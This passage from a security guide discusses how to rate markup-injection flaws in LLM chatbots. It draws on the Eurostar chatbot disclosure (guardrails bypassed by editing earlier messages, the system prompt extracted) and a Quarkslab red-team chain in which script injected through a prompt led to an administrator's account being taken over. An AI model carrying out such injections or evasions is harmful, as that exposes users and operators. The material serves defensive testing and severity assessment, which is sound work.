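In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict behaviour that a small test will miss. They found that the highest success rates among sampled prompts grow predictably as the number of prompts increases, which let them forecast behaviour for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. Their examples include help with dangerous chemistry, but they don't report a forecast for HTML. The method could help an operator estimate how often the model will write markup.

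The scanners' own statistics also need care. For samples of 30 or more, garak calculates confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the results. If the results contain no hits, neither will any new sample, so a simple bootstrap gives an interval from zero to zero. The figure of 3 divided by *n* is a better guide in that case. garak's *FAQ* says that the tool's results do not have scientific validity and warns against comparing scores from different kinds of test.

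Tests of the model can prove that an attack is possible, but not that it is impossible. Trying each wording a few dozen times is worthwhile because it shows how easily an attacker would succeed today. The decision to release the chatbot should depend on the fixed-text tests of each screen.

### The Eurostar dispute

When a test finds rendered markup, the operator has to decide how serious the flaw is. Two security firms' accounts of similar flaws show how much this judgment can vary.

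On 22 December 2025, the security firm Pen Test Partners publicly disclosed four flaws in the website chatbot of the train operator Eurostar. Its tester, Ross Donald, worked under Eurostar's vulnerability disclosure programme. According to CX Today, the system prompt told the chatbot to answer in HTML so it could link to help articles, and the page displayed that HTML without sanitising it. Donald easily got the model to return other HTML. The server checked only the latest message in a conversation for forbidden content, so he could bypass its guardrails by altering earlier messages. He also extracted the system prompt and found that the server accepted made-up identifiers for conversations and messages.

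Donald used only harmless markup and ran it only in his own chat window. He argued that the unchecked identifiers created "a clear path to a more serious stored or shared XSS", in which one user's markup would appear in another user's chat. He did not test that path. Pen Test Partners told City AM that it had not tried to open other people's conversations (*Eurostar's new AI chatbot left customers exposed*). According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the firm warned that the flaws would become more serious if Eurostar let the chatbot handle bookings or personal information.

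Eurostar's spokesperson told City AM that the chatbot had no access to other systems, that "no sensitive customer data was at risk", and that a customer login protected all data. Eurostar described the chatbot as an experimental service and said it had dealt promptly with any issues found in early testing. Pen Test Partners first reported the flaws on 11 June and received no reply for nearly a month. CX Today reports that the firm confirmed the fixes before publication, but quotes Donald as unsure whether Eurostar had fully fixed every issue.

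Michael D'Angelo, who works on Promptfoo, an open-source tool for testing language models, replied that most of the findings were not vulnerabilities. He counts a finding as a vulnerability only if someone crosses a security boundary, for instance by reading another user's data, and the tester demonstrates some harm. He argued that the leaked system prompt gave an attacker nothing useful and that the made-up identifiers had not opened anyone else's conversation. He accepted that the page should not have rendered the model's HTML, but rated this a minor bug because Donald had shown only self-XSS. He noted that HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for security researchers, normally excludes self-XSS unless it affects other accounts.

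D'Angelo was right about what Donald had demonstrated, but he acknowledged that testing access to other users' conversations would have been out of scope. Nobody tried that attack, so the lack of a demonstration is weak evidence that it would have failed. D'Angelo listed conditions that would make the flaw serious, including users being able to share conversations and support agents opening the transcripts. Only Eurostar knew whether either applied to its chatbot.

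Eurostar's statement describes what the chatbot could reach, but Eurostar did not say whether the chat window and the account pages shared an origin. If they did, an injected script could use the login of a signed-in customer.

### How the same kind of flaw led to an administrator's account

In 2026, Quarkslab described an attack that went much further. A customer had hired the firm for a red-team exercise, an authorised test in which the testers behave like real attackers. The testers started with an ordinary user's account on the customer's live system and ended up controlling an administrator's account.

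The testers ran one of Spikee's ready-made sets of prompts and noticed that the chatbot's page displayed a Markdown image they had requested. They then asked a simple question and told the model to end its answer with an inline frame containing a script. The page ran the script, but only in their own conversation, so at this point they had self-XSS, as in the Eurostar case.

Two ordinary web flaws turned it into a serious attack:

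- **A readable session cookie.** The cookie lacked the `HttpOnly` setting, so the injected script could read it.
- **Unchecked access to conversations.** Each conversation had a predictable web address, and the server never checked whether the person opening it was its owner. The site had no share button, but any logged-in user could open the address.

The attacker could therefore plant the script in their own conversation, send someone a link to that conversation, and collect that person's session cookie when they opened it. In Quarkslab's exercise, one click by an administrator was enough for the attacker to take over the whole platform.

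To protect its customer, Quarkslab demonstrates the attack on a reconstruction, a fictional medical assistant called FailMed AI. The original model is no longer available, so the firm made a custom version to reproduce the results. The reconstruction shows how the flaws combine, but it can't show how readily the original model complied, and readers have to rely on the firm's word for the takeover itself.

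Quarkslab calls the individual flaws modest. A company that rated them separately might have given all three low priority and left the route to the administrator's account open. Quarkslab mainly recommended validating and encoding every reply from the model, which would have stopped the script before the cookie or the conversation's address mattered.

### A rule for rating severity

The two cases suggest three questions to ask about any screen or program that interprets the model's markup:

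1. Who, other than the attacker, opens the output?
2. What can that person or program do?
3. Which steps of the attack did the tester demonstrate?

The first question includes the words "other than the attacker" because the victim may have started the conversation, as in the invoice attack on the bank's assistant. The bank first classified that flaw as affecting only the user, which reasonably described the first demonstration but understated the risk.

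The rating should rise with the privileges of the account a flaw exposes. A flaw that exposes one customer's account might be high. One that exposes the account of an administrator, or of an employee who can open every customer's records, should be critical. If only the attacker can ever open the output, the rating is low.

The report should state the evidence next to the rating, but incomplete evidence should not automatically lower the rating, because an untested route isn't necessarily safe. If support agents do open saved conversations but the tester had no permission to use the console, the operator should rate the flaw as though the attack works and arrange the missing test. D'Angelo reasonably objects to findings that depend on what a chatbot might do one day, so features that don't exist yet shouldn't raise the rating.

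By this rule, an outsider should rate the HTML flaw in Eurostar's chatbot as low on the published evidence, and note that nobody has established who else could open the conversations. Eurostar could have found this out in an afternoon with two test accounts. Quarkslab's attack is critical, and the testers demonstrated every step on the live system.

### Three findings in the clothing shop

Suppose the tester finds three flaws in the clothing shop's assistant.

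| Finding | Who else opens the output | Privileges | What the tester demonstrated | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chat window renders the bold tag | Nobody; other customers can't open the conversation, and support agents read it in their console, which is the next finding | None beyond the customer's own | A bold word in the test customer's window | Low |
| The support console renders the bold tag | Any support agent who takes over the chat | Access to every customer's records | A bold word in the test support account; no script | Critical |
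| The PDF generator loads an image from an address in the reply | The generator itself, on the shop's server | The server's network access | A request in the test server's log; no access to internal pages | High for now |

The low rating for the chat window depends on the assistant reading only the shop's own catalogue. If the shop lets the assistant read product reviews, a stranger can use a review to plant markup that attacks the customer. The shop should fix the window anyway, since replacing `innerHTML` with `textContent` changes only one line.

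The support console deserves a critical rating even if the model wrote the tag only once in 60 attempts, since one saved reply is enough for an attack. The tester doesn't have to run a script to justify the rating. Checking the console's Content Security Policy and cookie settings will show what obstacles an attacker would face. If a strict policy would block injected scripts, the shop might lower the rating to high, but the console would still need output encoding.

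The PDF generator is harder to rate because no person has to open anything. The tester's image showed that the shop's server will request an address the model supplies, but not what else that server can reach. The shop's network administrators can check this without an attack by trying to open the stock-control page, which has no password, from the same server. If the page opens, the finding becomes critical.
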